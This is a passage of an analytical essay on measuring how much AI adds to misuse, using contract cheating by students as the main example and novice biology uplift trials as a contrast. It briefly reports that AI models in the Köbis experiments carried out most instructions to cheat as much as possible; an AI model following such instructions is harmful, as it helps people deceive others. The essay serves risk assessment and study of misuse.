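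Anyone using the model should correct Equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant. As printed, it contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards. Under the paper's definitions, it should contain the curve without an assistant, which Clymer and colleagues define but never use in the equations. This is presumably a slip, since their explanation in words is correct, but it changes the result. In the example, the printed version would subtract 9 from 6 and give an uplift of −3, which is the effect of the safeguards, not of the assistant.

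The model can also produce a negative uplift without a slip. If safeguards took up two-thirds of everyone's time, the total would fall to 3, below the 4.5 for people without an assistant. This happens because, in the model, people keep trying to get past the safeguards however long it takes. In reality, many would give up on the assistant and do whatever they would have done without it, so the uplift would be closer to zero.

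A more serious limitation is that the model uses the same number of attempts, a, with and without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. The model therefore leaves out people who would try only because AI had made it cheap or easy, and for contract cheating these could be most of the people who matter.

At the invented university, students who buy an essay and students who ask a chatbot for one are almost certain to have something to hand in. Because the success rates with and without AI are nearly equal, the model would give an uplift close to zero, whether there were 750 new cheats or any other number.

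A developer could try to correct for this by setting *a* to the higher number of attempts expected after release. That works reasonably well if beginners almost never succeed without AI, because the extra attempts then add very little to the baseline. This may be true of large-scale attacks, which the model is meant for. The correction doesn't work for essays, because the model would count all the new cheaters as people who would have cheated successfully without AI.

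The model barely accounts for hired help. Clymer and colleagues define a beginner as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, which could still buy a fair amount of a specialist's time. The experts could allow for this when they estimate the success curve without AI, but the curve depends only on how long people spend, so the model would show no change if AI saved a misuser $20,000 but no time.

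Clymer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, though they think a developer can choose inputs that err on the side of caution. Other models don't fix the number of attempts. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI makes more people capable of an attack and, among capable people with less training, raises the share who would try. Murray and colleagues likewise ask their experts whether AI would attract less skilled attackers. This approach is more realistic, but it requires guessing how many people would try, and there is usually much less evidence about that than about how well they would do.

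### The displaced share

An assessor often knows how many people misuse an AI system but not how much harm there would be without it. If M people misuse the system and a share d of them (the displaced share) would have done the same harm another way, the uplift is M × (1 − d).

At the invented university, 150 of the 1,200 chatbot users would have bought work without the chatbot, and 300 would have plagiarised. The displaced share is therefore 450/1,200, or 37.5%, and the uplift is the remaining 750 students.

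Counting all the cheats before and after gives the same answer. Suppose that another 1,000 students used to plagiarise, besides the 350 who bought work, for a total of 1,350 cheats. Now 1,200 use the chatbot, 200 still buy work and 700 still plagiarise, for a total of 2,100. The difference is again 750.

The two methods give the same result only if the chatbot doesn't affect students who don't use it. If essay mills started using chatbots, cut their prices and won 100 new customers, the total would rise by 100. A calculation based on the 1,200 chatbot users would leave out these 100 students.

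The 350 buyers are 3.5% of students, close to the average in older surveys. If 15.7% of students had been buying, as in more recent but much less representative samples, there would have been 1,570 buyers. If the same fraction of them switched to the chatbot (150 out of 350, or about 43%), about 673 of the chatbot users would otherwise have bought work. Adding the 300 plagiarists brings the number displaced to about 973, and the uplift falls to about 227.

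The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of buying, including the 2% to 8% range for Australia. The number of chatbot users stays at 1,200 and the number of displaced plagiarists at 300.

| Students who bought work | Chatbot users who would have cheated anyway | Displaced share | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 386 | 32% | 814 |
| 3.5% | 450 | 37.5% | 750 |
| 5% | 514 | 43% | 686 |
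| 8% | 643 | 54% | 557 |
| 15.7% | 973 | 81% | 227 |

The uplift is between about 560 and 810 across the Australian range, so about half or more of the cheating is new despite the uncertainty in the surveys. With a baseline of 15.7%, however, most of it replaces cheating that would have happened anyway.

The fraction of buyers who switched is a guess, but the chatbot can't have displaced more than all 350 of them. Whatever anyone's motives, the uplift is therefore between 550, if all of them switched, and 900, if none did.

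When few people buy essays, the estimate depends more on the other alternatives. The 300 chatbot users who would otherwise have plagiarised reduce the uplift twice as much as the 150 who would have bought essays. If 600 would otherwise have plagiarised, the uplift would be 450, even with no change in the essay market. An assessor who studied only essay mills would therefore miss most of the baseline.

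Treating every cheat as equally harmful also affects the result. Suppose that plagiarism software would have caught half of the 300 plagiarists and that nobody catches the buyers or the chatbot users. If the harm is an undeserved mark, the baseline is 300 undeserved marks, 150 from plagiarists and 150 from buyers. With the chatbot there are 1,200, so the uplift is 900, even though only 750 more students cheat.

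Finally, the 37.5% is a share of students, not of assignments. Suppose each of the 1,200 students uses the chatbot for five assignments a year, and the 450 who would have cheated anyway would have cheated on two each. The chatbot writes 6,000 assignments, of which 900 replace cheating that would have happened without it. The displaced share is 15%, and the uplift is 5,100 dishonest assignments.

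## Price, speed and scale

Most of the dishonest assignments at the invented university were new because the example assumed that a free chatbot would attract many students who had never paid a writer. How realistic that is depends partly on how students respond to price.

Suppose one student would pay up to $300 for a finished 2,000-word essay, another up to $100 and another up to $20, while a fourth wouldn't take one even if it were free. If the only seller is an essay mill that charges $255, only the $300 student buys. If a freelancer then offers the same essay for $63, the $300 student switches and the $100 student starts cheating. Once a chatbot writes the essay for free, both of them switch again and the $20 student starts cheating too, while the fourth still does the work.

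So a fall in price can change which tool people use and also how many people cheat.

### What essays cost and how long they took

The prices in this example are close to real ones. Turnitin's *The 411 on Contract Cheating* (2019) reports an average price of $182 for a 1,428-word paper, which works out to about $255 for 2,000 words. Turnitin sells software that detects cheating and has an interest in making the market look large, but its price is plausible. The World reported a price of $40 a page, at which eight pages would cost $320.

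Freelancers who dealt directly with students charged much less. In the study that found so many writers in Kenya, Lancaster searched the freelance marketplace Fiverr for "write essay" and found 103 listings from 96 providers. The typical price was $31.73 per 1,000 words, or about $63 for our 2,000-word essay. Lancaster estimated that these providers had sold around $270,000 of essays, which at that price would be about 4,250 essays of this length, or 44 per provider.

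Those prices date from 2016. By October 2018, the average advertised price on the site had fallen to $5.73 per 1,000 words, so a student could order the essay for about $11. An essay at that price may have been barely good enough to hand in. Still, $11 is close to free, so if chatbots led many students to start cheating four years later, removing the fee is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Essay mills still advertise, and a 2025 promotional ranking in The Jerusalem Post listed starting prices of $10 to $13 a page, or $80 to $104 for eight pages. Starting prices usually apply to the easiest orders with the longest deadlines, so many students would pay more.

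A chatbot can do the same job for free. In early 2023, two academics gave the free version of ChatGPT one of their own questions for a 2,000-word essay. They called the result relevant and well expressed in *What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence?*, published by the British Educational Research Association. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, and Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that they now produce credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds.

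Human writers took days. Wallace and Newton (2014), in *Turnaround time and market capacity in contract cheating*, examined 132 requests for university assignments on two websites between 2009 and 2013. Where students gave a deadline, they wanted the work in about five days on average, and 24% wanted it within a day. Writers appeared to finish 80% of the jobs on time. (Turnitin gives a delivery time of 4.5 days, but took it from this study, so it isn't a second measurement.)

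The five days reflect what students asked for, and writers could often work faster for a higher fee. But a student who first thought of cheating at 11 p.m., with the essay due at midnight, had almost no chance of buying one. Wallace and Newton suspect that time pressure drives students to cheat. If so, students are most tempted when they have the least time to hire a writer, and a chatbot is still available then.

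### What students said they would pay

*Contract cheating & the market in essays* (Rigby, Burton and colleagues, 2015) tested how price, grade and risk affect the decision to buy an essay. This is the experiment Newton described, with 90 British undergraduates from three universities, all of whom had a real assignment due in two or three weeks.

The researchers asked each student to choose eight times between buying one of three essays for that assignment and writing their own. The essays had guaranteed grades, from a third (the lowest pass) to a first (the highest), and cost between £25 and £100. The chance of being caught was one in 1,000 or one in 100, and the penalty was a zero for the course or repeating the year. Students also predicted the grade they would get for their own work. In a separate task, they chose between gambles, one of which paid out in real money, so that the researchers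 could estimate how much each student disliked risk.

Most of the students willing to buy did so only on some occasions, so they were responding to the terms. A statistical model fitted the choices best when it split the students into those who would hardly ever buy and those who would buy if the terms were good enough.

A student in the more willing group who expected a third would pay up to £277 for a first-class essay with the lowest risk and penalty. A student who already expected a first would still pay £93 for a first-class essay, just to avoid the work. No essay was worth paying for if it carried a one in 100 chance of having to repeat the year.

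The table turns these results into a demand curve, which shows how many people would buy at each price. It applies Rigby and colleagues' published estimates to an essay that has the lowest risk and penalty and would get the grade the student expects without help. The last column is for native English speakers who are neutral about risk. The model places about 72% of them in the reluctant group.

| Price | Reluctant group who would buy | Willing group who would buy | Both groups combined |
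|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.2% | 47% | 13% |
| £50 | 0.9% | 64% | 18% |
| £25 | 1.7% | 72% | 21% |
| £0 | 3.5% | 78% | 24% |

The percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts, because the choices were hypothetical and the experiment guaranteed the grade. However, Rigby and colleagues note that some students may have hidden their interest because academics ran the session. The percentages also depend on the mix of students. Fifteen of the 18 students for whom English was an additional language were willing to buy, although the researchers warn against generalising from so few.

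How the combined rate changes with price is more informative than its level at any one price. Within the range tested, cutting the price from £100 to £25 raises the rate by about half. This is good evidence that cheaper essays would attract new buyers as well as saving existing ones money.

The bottom row is much less reliable, because nobody in the experiment could buy an essay for less than £25. It rests on the assumption that cutting the price from £25 to nothing has the same effect as any other £25 cut. The effect may be larger, because people who get an essay for free don't have to enter card details or leave a record of the payment.

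A bigger difficulty is that price was only one of the things that put students off. In the model, buying an essay has a fixed value regardless of its price or grade. This value combines the time saved, the discomfort of being dishonest and the risk of punishment, which the experiment couldn't separate. For the reluctant group, it is strongly negative. On the published estimates, these students would have needed a free essay and a payment of about £114 before handing the essay in was as attractive as doing the work.

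A chatbot could change this fixed value as well as the price. Rigby and colleagues point out that people cheat more readily when they can still think of themselves as honest, and that some see buying an essay as more blatant than copying and pasting. A student can ask a chatbot for an outline, then for help with a paragraph, and end up with a whole essay without deciding to buy one.

Suppose that using a chatbot halves the reluctant group's aversion. The share of this group who would accept a free essay then rises from 3.5% to 16%, and the combined rate from 24% to 33%. Cutting the price from £25 to nothing added only three percentage points. An experiment about buying essays can't show whether chatbots reduce the aversion by half, or at all, so it can't establish how many students would use a free one.

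### Switching, cheating more often and starting to cheat

The total number of dishonest essays can rise even if no new students cheat. Leaving aside the 300 chatbot users at the invented university who would otherwise have copied from websites, 150 would have bought two assignments a year each, and 750 would have done all their own work. All 900 now get five a year from the chatbot, so the 150 who would have cheated anyway get 450 more a year between them.

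| What changed | Chatbot assignments | Would have been dishonest anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers switched to the chatbot | 300 | 300 |
| The same buyers cheated more often | 450 | 0 |
| Other students started cheating | 3,750 | 0 |
| Total | 4,500 | 300 |

Only the switching is pure substitution. The other 4,200 assignments are new dishonest work, including the 450 from students who were already cheating.

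We can write the same calculation with symbols. If B buyers used to buy q₀ assignments each and now get q₁ from a chatbot, and E new cheats get r each, then:

chatbot assignments = B·q₀ + B·(q₁ − q₀) + E·r

The uplift is the last two terms. It is zero only if the buyers cheat no more often than before and nobody else starts.

Free AI essays give existing buyers a reason to cheat more often. Rigby and colleagues asked about one particular assignment because a student might buy an essay for a course they are failing but not for one they are good at. At $255, a student may find it worth buying only an essay they would otherwise fail. If essays are free, the same student can also have AI write the ones they find dull. Price may partly explain why the average buyer bought only 1.64 papers, by Turnitin's estimate.

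These effects are easy to confuse in survey results. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a large survey by Chirikov and colleagues, which estimates that about one in ten US undergraduates who use AI have handed in AI-generated content knowing it might not be allowed. That figure includes both former essay-mill customers and people who had never cheated before, and it doesn't show how many such assignments each group handed in.

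### Deadline week

Human writers also have limited time, and students' deadlines tend to fall in the same few weeks. If 500 students want to buy an essay in one of those weeks but the writers can finish only 400, 100 students go without. A chatbot could write all 500, so it would add 100 dishonest essays even at the same price.

A chatbot's extra capacity matters only when demand exceeds what human writers can supply. If only 300 students want an essay at that price, the writers can serve them all without the chatbot.

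Before chatbots, demand probably limited the amount of hired work most of the time. Wallace and Newton found that for every freelancer who won a job, an average of ten others had offered to do it within the deadline. They concluded that the market had "abundant excess capacity".

The number of bids may exaggerate how many writers are available, because one person can bid for many jobs. If 11 writers all bid for the same 11 jobs and each wins one, every job has ten losing bidders but no writer is free. The study also covered several years of requests and didn't analyze the busiest weeks separately.

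A rough calculation still supports their conclusion. *Kenyans Did College Students' Homework For Years. Then A.I. Arrived* (Satariano and Mozur, 2026) describes a writer, Teresios Bundi, who estimates having written more than 2,500 essays in 12 years, or about four a week. If Nairobi's 40,000 writers had all worked at that pace, they would have produced about 8 million essays a year. Turnitin's figures for student numbers, buyers and papers per buyer imply only about 1.4 million purchases a year in the main English-speaking countries.

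If as many as a quarter of those purchases had fallen in a single week, the writers would have had to produce about 355,000 essays. Bundi sometimes wrote three in a day, and at that pace 40,000 writers could finish 840,000 in a week. Many were part-timers who couldn't have kept this up, and a nursing graduate can't necessarily write about econometrics. But the writers would have had enough time even at half that pace.

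They could also hire help. Bundi set up an essay company in 2015, charged $40 to $70 an essay and shared the orders with hired students. Satariano and Mozur report that Bundi rented a house near a university and filled it with desks and mattresses so the students could work between classes and sleep when they were too tired to write.

Essay mills' advertising also suggests that they have spare capacity. Turnitin's *How essay mills make it easy to buy an essay* describes discounts and countdown clocks in the middle and at the end of term, when deadlines cluster. A business with more orders than it could handle would have little reason to offer discounts, although some may be taken off an inflated price.

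But although writers had time to spare when an essay cost $63, they couldn't have met the demand for free ones. Bundi's first job was a two-page paper that took three hours and paid $7. Competition among writers can't push the price much below what somebody will accept for those hours. Students at the invented university get 6,000 assignments a year from the chatbot, which would take one writer 2,000 working days at three a day.

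An AI company's costs barely change whether students request 600 essays or 6,000, even if they all ask on the same Sunday night. This capacity matters a great deal once the price is close to zero, even if human capacity was rarely the limit at the old prices. Without it, the students attracted by a free service would soon have had to wait.

### Essay mills that use AI

Essay-mill writers can use chatbots too, which makes hiring them faster and cheaper. In *What is Next for Essay Mills?*, written in the year after ChatGPT's release, Plagiarism Today guessed that many writers were already using them, with or without the mill's permission. Turnitin now describes mills that use AI to produce work in bulk and advertise lower prices and shorter delivery times. Some also sell a rewriting service to students who have an AI draft and fear that a teacher will recognise it. According to *Pendant des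 années, plus de 40 000 Kenyans étaient rémunérées*, an article on a French technology site, such rewriting is most of what remains of Nairobi's essay trade.

Some sellers have little need for writers. Fast Company reports on a study of social media advertising that named 11 AI writing services, some of which offered to write entire essays. Many seemed to be existing chatbots with a few added instructions. Their customers may be paying for something they could have had for free, which would mean that free chatbots don't reach every student.

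Prices may fall further. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, found that when workers and clients use the same AI tools, prices come to be based on the faster working time. The freelancers were not specifically essay writers, but a student who knows that a chatbot can write an essay in seconds will probably also object to paying for three hours of work.

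Plagiarism Today predicted instead that mills would raise prices and concentrate on harder work such as dissertations, since no mill can undercut a free chatbot. In Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023), Lancaster similarly expected the market for quick, ordinary essays to disappear. Ordinary essays could get cheaper even as the average price rises, because the remaining customers want dissertations. The advertised prices from 2025 don't show whether this has happened, because they cover only the cheapest orders.

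If AI does make ordinary essays cheaper, today's essay-mill price understates what students would pay without AI. Suppose a mill's price for a 2,000-word essay falls from $255 to $90 because its writers start using chatbots. An assessor who compares a chatbot with the $90 service will find a fairly cheap human alternative and conclude that AI adds little, even though the service would still cost $255 without AI.

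The $255 price therefore belongs in a pre-AI baseline and the $90 price in a post-AI one.

Paid essay writers who use AI also complicate the count of misuses. In the AI company's records, a writer who uses a chatbot to fill 20 orders a week looks like one student cheating 20 times. The chatbot added none of those essays if the customers would have bought them all anyway, and it added five if five customers ordered only because the price had fallen.

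## Skill floors, access and quality

A student who can't write an econometrics essay can pay someone to write one and hand it in. A chatbot that writes the same essay doesn't lower the skill floor by much, because hired writers had already brought it close to zero.

A trial of capability uplift can easily miss the help that people could already buy. Suppose researchers ask students who have never studied econometrics to produce a passing essay within a week, and 10 of the 100 students with web search succeed, as do 90 of the 100 with a chatbot. If the researchers had given another 100 students $300 each to hire a writer, perhaps 70 would have succeeded. The chatbot would then add 20 successes compared with hiring a writer, rather than the 80 it adds compared with web search.

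People can buy a skill only from someone who has it and is willing to use it for their purpose. Many people will write essays for students, so AI mostly makes that help easier to get. Students don't have to pay, trust a stranger or do something that feels like hiring an accomplice. Hardly anyone will sell the expertise needed for a biological weapon, so a person who lacks it may be unable to buy it at any price, and AI could lower the skill floor itself.

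### What stops students from hiring a writer

Rundle and colleagues asked students to rate 21 possible reasons for not paying someone to do their work, from 1 ("not a reason at all") to 5 (the main reason). They excluded the 27 people who admitted having paid, leaving only students who might start cheating with a chatbot. The table gives some of the average ratings and a judgement on whether a free chatbot removes each obstacle.

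| Reason for not paying someone | Average rating | Does a free chatbot remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong or immoral | 4.20 | Only if using a chatbot feels less wrong |
| I want the sense of achievement | 3.86 | No |
| I would feel shame, guilt or remorse | 3.77 | Only if using a chatbot feels less wrong |
| I am afraid of getting caught | 3.05 | Depends on the university |
| I don't trust people to do it well | 2.93 | Partly |
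| I don't trust people to do it on time | 2.34 | Yes |
| I wouldn't know where to find a writer | 2.09 | Yes |
| I can't afford it | 2.00 | Yes |
| I couldn't find a writer for the topic | 1.29 | Yes |

The last row comes closest to measuring a shortage of skilled help for hire, and it has one of the lowest ratings of the 21 reasons. In general, students said that the obstacles a chatbot certainly removes mattered least.

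These reasons may still matter. Even with an average of 2.00 for cost, money could have been the main reason for a minority of students, and even a small minority would be large compared with the few percent who bought work. The sample was also 87.5% female and more than half Australian, so the averages may not hold for other students.

Trust is an obstacle because essay mills sometimes let customers down. Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018), in *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, posed as a management student called Ryan to chat with staff at five mills. They then ordered two essays from different mills. One never arrived, so they had to reclaim the money through their credit card company and order from a third mill.

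The five websites put a lot of effort into reassuring buyers, presumably because buyers worry. All five had something to suggest a legitimate business, such as a British phone number, and four promised confidentiality. One offered £5,000 if an essay contained plagiarism. The mill that took the money and sent nothing had advertised 24-hour customer service, so buyers couldn't rely on these promises to pick a good mill.

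Some sellers also blackmail their customers. Researchers quoted in the University of Glasgow's *‘Essay Mills’ Pose Serious Risk to Scottish Universities* confirmed that this had happened in Scotland, though they couldn't say how often.

Few students seem to have known that essay sellers might blackmail them, so fear of blackmail may not draw many students to chatbots. In *Contract cheating and blackmail*, Yorke, Sefcik and Veeran-Colton (2020) took 587 students in Western Australia through an online scenario about buying an essay. Their later summary with the same title (2022) reports that about 90% of the students hadn't known that sellers might extort money.

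Nine in ten students had never heard of this danger, so it can't have deterred many of them. Removing it mainly spares people who would have bought essays anyway. Universities could have deterred more students by publicising the risk, because half of the few who chose to cheat in the scenario changed their minds once the researchers told them about it.

### Whether using AI feels less wrong

Going by the ratings, students' sense of wrongdoing matters more than these practical obstacles, but AI's effect on it is harder to determine. For *Comparing Student Attitudes of Cheating Behaviors in the Physical and Online Environments*, Adzima (2025) asked 328 students at a small American college how serious they considered various kinds of cheating. When asked about a classroom course, 58% called letting someone else write a paper "extremely serious", compared with 49% for buying a paper and 41% for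 having AI write it. The figure for using AI on a homework assignment was 25%.

Students seem to consider having AI write a whole paper somewhat less serious than buying one, but the gap is only eight percentage points. Including those who chose "very serious", 63% disapprove of AI-written papers, compared with 71% for bought ones. The much lower figure for homework suggests that students object less when the task is smaller. Adzima also found that students generally reported less of the behaviours they considered more serious, so these differences in attitude probably have some effect on what students do.

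A survey of students in five countries suggests a bigger change. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, asked them whether they would use ChatGPT to help with their studies the following term. About 26% said no, mainly because they didn't know how to use it or didn't need it. Ethics and fear of punishment were less common reasons. The students surveyed by Rundle and colleagues ranked morality first among their reasons, but they were asked about paying someone to do an assignment, whereas students can use ChatGPT to study honestly. We therefore can't use the two surveys to estimate how much guilt a student avoids by choosing a chatbot over a hired writer for the same essay.

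An experiment can come closer by giving people the same chance to cheat through a human or a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people watch die rolls, report the numbers, and earn more for reporting higher numbers. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

In another version, participants let a machine do the reporting and set a dial anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy. The dial let people profit from lies without lying themselves or explicitly telling the machine to lie.

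Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. In a similar game about taxes, the difference was small: participants told human helpers to declare 85.0% of their income on average, and machines 82.9%.

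These results suggest that replacing a person with a machine doesn't remove much guilt on its own. Being able to stay vague about the request seems to matter much more. A student has to be explicit when ordering an essay from a mill, but can paste a question into a chatbot and just ask for "help". However, the games were played for a few cents, and nobody in them had to look for a dishonest stranger.

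### The marks that bought and AI-written essays earn

An assessor who treats hired writers as a perfect substitute for AI assumes that the writers do good work. Researchers have tested this assumption by buying essays and having academics mark them.

Lisa Lines, a historian at the University of New South Wales, bought 26 history essays from 13 websites. The academics who marked them thought real students had written them. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), two of the 13 undergraduate essays and six of the 13 master's essays failed, often because the writer had apparently misunderstood the question. One essay at each level earned the highest possible grade.

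Medway and colleagues had ten academics mark the two essays they had received. The average marks were 60.3 and 59.5, and no marker gave either essay less than 40, the usual pass mark in Britain. But the markers disagreed widely: one gave the two essays 40 and 70, while another gave them 75 and 58. Only three of the ten preferred the second essay, which was supposed to be first-class work and cost £120 more.

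Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan bought 54 assignments from 18 sites. They found that 52% of the work fell short of the pass mark, according to *dangers of contract cheating*, a student guide from Coast Mountain College Library. About 30% of the orders were late, had missing sections or had similar problems.

Neither of the two essays in the smallest set failed, while about half failed in a larger and more varied set. The samples are small, and a researcher ordering from a site for the first time may choose worse than a regular customer with a trusted writer. Still, a student who paid for an essay ran a considerable risk of failing with it.

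The work of early chatbots was also uneven. Ibrahim and colleagues collected ten questions for each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi, along with three students' answers to each question. They had ChatGPT write three more answers to each question, shuffled all the answers together and gave them to three graders. ChatGPT matched or beat the students in nine courses. It fell furthest behind on mathematical questions but came close on questions that called for creativity, averaging 7.5 to the students' 7.9.

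That comparison is now out of date, and it was with students' own work, not bought essays. A year later, researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers and essays for first-, second- and third-year university modules. BBC News' *AI can beat university students, study suggests* reports that the AI answers earned higher marks than the real students' in the first two years but did worse in the third-year exams. The researchers thought this was consistent with AI's difficulty with abstract reasoning. Models have since become much better at both reasoning and mathematics, so neither weakness is a good guide to the marks a student would get with AI today.

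More recent evidence comes from students' grades. *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (Groves, 2026) describes a study by Igor Chirikov of more than 500,000 students at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. In courses where AI could help with much of the assessed writing, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or 30%, from its 2022 level, which implies an increase from roughly 43% to 56%. The figures don't separate students who handed in a chatbot's essay from those who used AI to study or to tidy up their own prose. But we would expect this rise if AI-assisted work now usually earns good marks.

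A chatbot that is more reliable than an essay mill can add harm even if all its users would otherwise have paid the mill. At the invented university, 150 of the students who used the chatbot would otherwise have bought work. Suppose each hands in one essay, and 30% of bought essays fail but only 10% of the chatbot's do. The number of undeserved passes among these students then rises from 105 to 135. An assessor who counted the 150 as fully displaced would miss the 30 extra passes.

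### When nobody will sell the help

So far, the human substitutes have been people who write dishonest essays for a living. Most people are less obliging. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. (The models were from 2024 or earlier. In the die-roll game, an explicit prohibition at the end of the request usually stopped them, while milder reminders often failed. AI can't add access to help that it also refuses to give.)

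People's reluctance to help with misuse is only a minor obstacle if the person seeking help can keep asking others. Suppose one in three writers would agree to write a dishonest essay. A student who asks five of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one who will.

Suppose that one expert in 1,000 would knowingly help a stranger with a biological weapon. The stranger would have to ask about 700 experts to have an even chance of finding one, and any of the others could call the police. The real proportion is unknown, but if it is anywhere near this low, being able to pay an expert makes little difference.

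Some would-be attackers already have the necessary training or belong to a group with someone who does, and AI may add little to what they can do. The concern is mostly about novices. If an AI system could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert, it would lower the skill floor, which a chatbot that only writes essays could not do.

### Trials with novices in biology

The best-known early trials tested planning and research, not practical work. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a 2023 chatbot as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) gave research tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well. On a 10-point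 scale, answers were more accurate with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Later models did better at this kind of task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the safety report it published with the model, describes a trial with small groups. People with the model averaged 63% on a planning exercise, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

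Even a good plan has to be carried out in a laboratory. The 153-person trial mentioned earlier is the largest test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks to work on over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Together, the tasks stood in for a longer procedure that could have harmful uses.

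The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. Participants were told what result they had to produce for each task but not how to produce it. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

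The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI had sharply lowered the skill floor, many more of the people with AI should have finished.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. These experts overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, and risk models that rely on similar guesses could be wrong in the same way.

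Other measures from the trial favour AI a little. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and on one of those they finished about six days sooner on average. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

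The researchers also checked who benefited from AI, using the only task that enough people completed to allow a comparison. If AI replaces skill, it should help the least able participants most. The researchers found no sign that it helped people more if they had lower scores on a reasoning test or less experience of biology, although it takes a lot of data to detect such differences. People who used AI more heavily didn't do better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a description.

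During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This should make us cautious about studies that only ask users how useful AI is.

All of this applies to models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back and people are getting better at using AI. A 2026 model might help the same novices much more, but we can't estimate how much more from this trial.

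### Why a trial against web search doesn't measure marginal uplift

Even a perfect version of this trial with the latest models would measure only capability uplift. Like other trials of its kind, it leaves out hired help and how many people would try, and it can't show whether they would persist.

Hong and colleagues wanted to know what a novice could do alone, so it was sensible to rule out help from other people. They blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants read online forums but not post questions.

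Participants also had good reasons to keep going, because they received an hourly wage, a bonus for completing the study, and a fully equipped laboratory with materials. On average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Someone working alone, without pay and afraid of arrest, might give up in the first week. The trial is weak evidence that AI could affect this, because people with AI were more likely to start tasks and get further with them.

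An invented example shows how these omissions change the estimate. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, and a trial finds that 5% of novices succeed with web search and 7% with AI. If all of them work alone and none gives up, AI adds two successes. Each later row of the table adds one complication.

| What the estimate includes | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Uplift |
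|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone and keeps going | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 people hire an expert, and half of them succeed | 14 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| Of the other 80, only 20 keep going without AI and 40 with it | 11 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| AI attracts another 100 people, and 50 keep going | 11 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

The uplift in the last row is more than twice that in the first, although the trial's result was the same in every row. Hired help reduces the estimate because AI adds nothing for people who stay with their expert. The uplift could be negative for some people who have hired an expert. If five of the 20 replaced the expert with a free AI system, their expected successes would fall from 2.5 to less than 0.5.

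For biological weapons, the number of people who can hire an expert is probably close to zero. If all 100 people had to work alone and the same shares of them kept going, the uplift in the last row would rise only slightly, from 5.3 to about 5.8. If AI then attracted 10 new people instead of 100, the uplift would fall to 2.6. In this example, leaving out hired help causes only a small error, and the estimate depends much more on how many people would try.

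## Detection and deterrence

How many people try something dishonest depends partly on how likely they think they are to get caught. A hired writer and a chatbot can produce equally good essays and still differ in this. The expected cost of cheating combines the risk with the price:

expected cost = price + (chance of detection × cost of the penalty)

Suppose the penalty is repeating a year, which would cost a student $20,000 in fees and delayed earnings.

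| Source of the essay | Price | Chance of detection | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay mill | $100 | 1% | $300 |
| Chatbot whose writing is easy to recognise | $0 | 5% | $1,000 |
| Chatbot whose writing is hard to recognise | $0 | 0.5% | $100 |

Now suppose that 250 students would cheat at an expected cost of $300, and that another 400 would cheat only if that cost fell to $100. While the chatbot's writing is easy to recognise, the 250 use the mill, the 400 do their own work, and the chatbot adds no cheating. Once its writing becomes hard to recognise, all 650 use it. The chatbot then adds 400 cheats, even though it was already free. With a penalty this large, an extra half a percentage point in the chance of detection adds as much to the expected cost of cheating as the mill's entire fee.

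Detection also reduces harm directly, since students who are caught lose their marks. But at a 0.5% chance of detection, the university would catch only about three of the 650. When detection is rare, it reduces harm mainly by deterring people.

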